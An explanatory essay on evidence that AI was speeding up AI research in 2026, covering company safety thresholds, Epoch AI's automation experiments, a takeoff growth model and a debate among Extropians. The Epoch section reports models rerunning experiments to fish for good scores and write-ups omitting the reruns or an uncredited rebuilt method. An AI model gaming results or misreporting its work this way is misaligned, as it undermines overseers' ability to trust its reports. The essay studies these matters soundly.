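The result was higher than some specialists had expected. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

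### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that this threshold is met only if the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Automated research, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs, must also be a plausible cause.

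In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had greatly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which the company was less sure. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. It thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true one was above 2. METR used numbers from that version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

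In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Because the threshold includes expected progress, the company could meet it before anyone measured a doubling.

Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold on observed progress. The public figures can't confirm or rule this out, because they range from 1.5 to 2.8 and the threshold is 2. It makes sense for an early warning to count expected speed-ups, since a company that waits for one to happen has less time to prepare.

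### Google DeepMind finds no significant speed-up

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. According to FutureSearch, the company's summary document for the model lists its thresholds for automating and for accelerating AI research as not reached.

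On 29 November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train, debug and improve its successors. This is a much looser meaning than Yudkowsky's idea of a seed AI, which rewrites itself.

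Kavukcuoglu's remark and the October report could both be right. If each advance is harder to find than the last, AI help may be keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. Kurzweil expected much the same of Moore's law. The company's position may also have changed during the autumn. But an interview remark is weaker evidence than a formal safety report, and FutureSearch forecasts only about a 30 per cent chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing one of its thresholds for AI research by late 2027.

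### Can a model do the research alone?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested a harder ability than helping researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a new way of training language models. Epoch AI compared their inventions with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced it. Each got 3,000 hours of time on specialised chips, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. Each had to think of ideas, program them, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

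On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 per cent when Epoch compared results after similar amounts of time. Even that gain seemed to come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a good score, even though their own notes indicated that this would inflate their results. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up did not mention the reruns. A human researcher therefore has to check everything, which takes up some of the time the AI saves.

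Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the human method without saying so. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but stopped after several bad results. Neither fully matched the original. The difficulty therefore includes making a known idea work as well as finding a good one.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies. In each, agents received the central question of an unpublished paper, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They completed all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors graded the work and rejected both results. Epoch also tested whether AI could automate its own staff's work, trying six models on 11 realistic tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch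 Brief*, concluded "not yet".

These failures are compatible with METR's estimate, because an assistant that does the engineering quickly can make a good researcher much faster even if it is poor at research. The failures are evidence against the idea that a company could already leave its models to improve themselves. But Epoch used one human method and a few models, and Owen and Bye think models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

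### What would make the speed-up feed on itself

Cotra worked backwards from METR's figure to estimate how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers:

1. A model's ability depends on its training compute and the quality of the algorithms. Compute did not grow faster, so better algorithms must account for all the extra speed. If algorithms had supplied half of the earlier progress, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If they had supplied two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allowed a range of 2 to 3.
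2. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of progress varies with the square root of labour. Getting 2 to 3 times the progress from the same computers then takes 4 to 9 times the labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of this, the necessary gain in labour might be about tenfold.

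Anthropic's staff informally reported a roughly twelvefold gain. The agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence, given METR's doubts about such reports. Cotra stressed that a tenfold gain is like each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, rather than like hiring nine more people for every researcher. Yudkowsky's 1996 thought experiment also involved this kind of speedup, which makes Hanson's comparisons with growing numbers of researchers less useful here.

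On these figures, ten times the labour produces only twice the progress. Whether the process can accelerate further depends on how much better software gets from each round of research, and how much it needs experiments. Davidson's 2023 figure for the first quantity, *r*, was about 1.25 doublings of software quality for each doubling of cumulative research. Let *a* be the importance of labour relative to experiments, so that research output is proportional to

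labour^a × experiment compute^(1 − a)

Suppose AI does all the labour, its output rises in step with the quality of its software, and the computers stay the same. The exponent in the simple growth model is then

k = 1 + a − 1/r

Each doubling of software quality takes less time than the last only if *k* is above 1, which means that *r* must be greater than 1/*a*. Neither Cotra nor Davidson did this calculation, but it puts their assumptions together:

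| Importance of labour, *a* | *r* needed for acceleration | *k* if *r* is 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (experiments don't matter) | Above 1 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | Above 1.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 (Cotra's simple model) | Above 2 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | Above 4 | 0.45 |

If experiments matter as much as labour, Davidson's figure is too low for software progress to keep accelerating by itself. Each doubling would take about 23 per cent longer than the one before, even with AIs doing all the research. Progress could still be very fast at first, and companies would keep adding computers. But if labour matters somewhat more, or the returns to research are higher than Davidson thought, software progress would accelerate. Both Davidson's figure and Cotra's assumption of equal importance are rough, so the evidence doesn't establish which of these would happen.

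METR's estimate doesn't establish that *k* is above 1 either. It shows that AI help has raised the speed of progress once, which could also happen if *k* were below 1. A better test would be whether the speed keeps rising after AI has taken over nearly all the labour, while computing power grows no faster than before.

Cotra thinks that automation will by default speed researchers up further, and that if the speedup compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz thinks full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. Both conclusions depend on the returns staying high enough, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

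### Gradual inside, sudden outside

Christiano argued in 2021 that an AI that was mediocre at improving AI would come before one that was great at it, and this has happened. Yudkowsky accepted the order of events but thought the gap might be as short as a month or an hour. It has already lasted longer than that, since AI has been speeding up research at Anthropic for several months while people still direct the work.

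Mowshowitz notes that someone who sees only public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, and otherwise continued at its old rate. When Anthropic's internal models are included, the data look more like a steady acceleration. A takeoff could therefore look gradual to the developer and abrupt to everyone else, because the developer begins using its models some time before it releases them.

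The record since 2022 fits Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's, but it can't rule out a later jump. Yudkowsky expected trends to look ordinary until shortly before a critical point, and AI that still needs human researchers hasn't reached that point.

### How far ahead the leaders are

The leading companies are close together. On 30 September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Google's new model a score of 53 on an intelligence index, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's previous model above its cheaper Flash class had scored 30, so the company gained 23 points in a little over seven months. Mantell and Stewart reported that on Epoch's index in October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place, while Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1.

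Epoch found that the best models with downloadable weights, which anyone can run and modify, scored about as well on cybersecurity in October as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier.

So far this looks much more like Hanson's shared takeoff than Yudkowsky's local one. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that AI projects would have too little in common to use each other's improvements easily. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because rivals could use it to speed up their own work, which is closer to what Hanson expected.

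But the same lead in months can matter more if progress speeds up. A six-month lead equals a year of progress at the old rate if the leaders improve twice as fast as before, and five years if they improve ten times as fast. Rankings of public models also omit the models that companies keep private, and Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that these are more powerful. The close public race is therefore good evidence that no company has pulled far ahead yet, but weaker evidence that none will.

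### The Extropians meet again

On 9 January 2026, ten months before METR published its estimate, Max More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and the transhumanist Natasha Vita-More met online to debate AI. According to Mindplex, whose writer is openly pro-AI, they mostly discussed whether anyone should build superintelligence. Speed was a smaller part of the dispute than in 1998, when the same circle argued about whether superintelligence would arrive in a "swell" or a "spike".

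Yudkowsky maintained that if anyone builds a superintelligence with current methods, everyone will die. He argued that an AI could kill people without hating them, because it might use their atoms for something else. He now regards Friendly AI, his project of the early 2000s, as a failure, because developers can't see inside large language models well enough to know what they do or why. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. He would consider this a success if humanity survived, even if the bombing started a conventional war.

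More mainly argued that not building AGI would do harm, because everyone alive is dying of ageing and AGI could help to prevent it. This is a strong reason to want AGI eventually, but delaying it by a few years has very different consequences from giving it up. If Yudkowsky is right about the danger, building AGI sooner won't save the people More is worried about.

Sandberg and Yudkowsky each said he might have originated the story of the AI that turns everything into paperclips, which Bostrom later made famous. Mindplex doesn't say who made the other arguments against Yudkowsky. One was that it would be better to aim for several layers of imperfect safeguards, like slices of Swiss cheese, than for perfect safety. Another was that society could build a "technological immune system" of defences such as vaccines, instead of trying to control everything. These defences need time to work, so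 they are much more promising in a soft takeoff than in one that lasts a few days.

Some participants expected today's language models to be only tools that people use to build the next kind of AI, which might be easier to understand. A model that can't read its own weights has to improve AI much as people do, by training and testing new versions, and the computers available limit how quickly it can do that. An AI that understood its own design, like the one Yudkowsky imagined in 2000, might need far fewer experiments.
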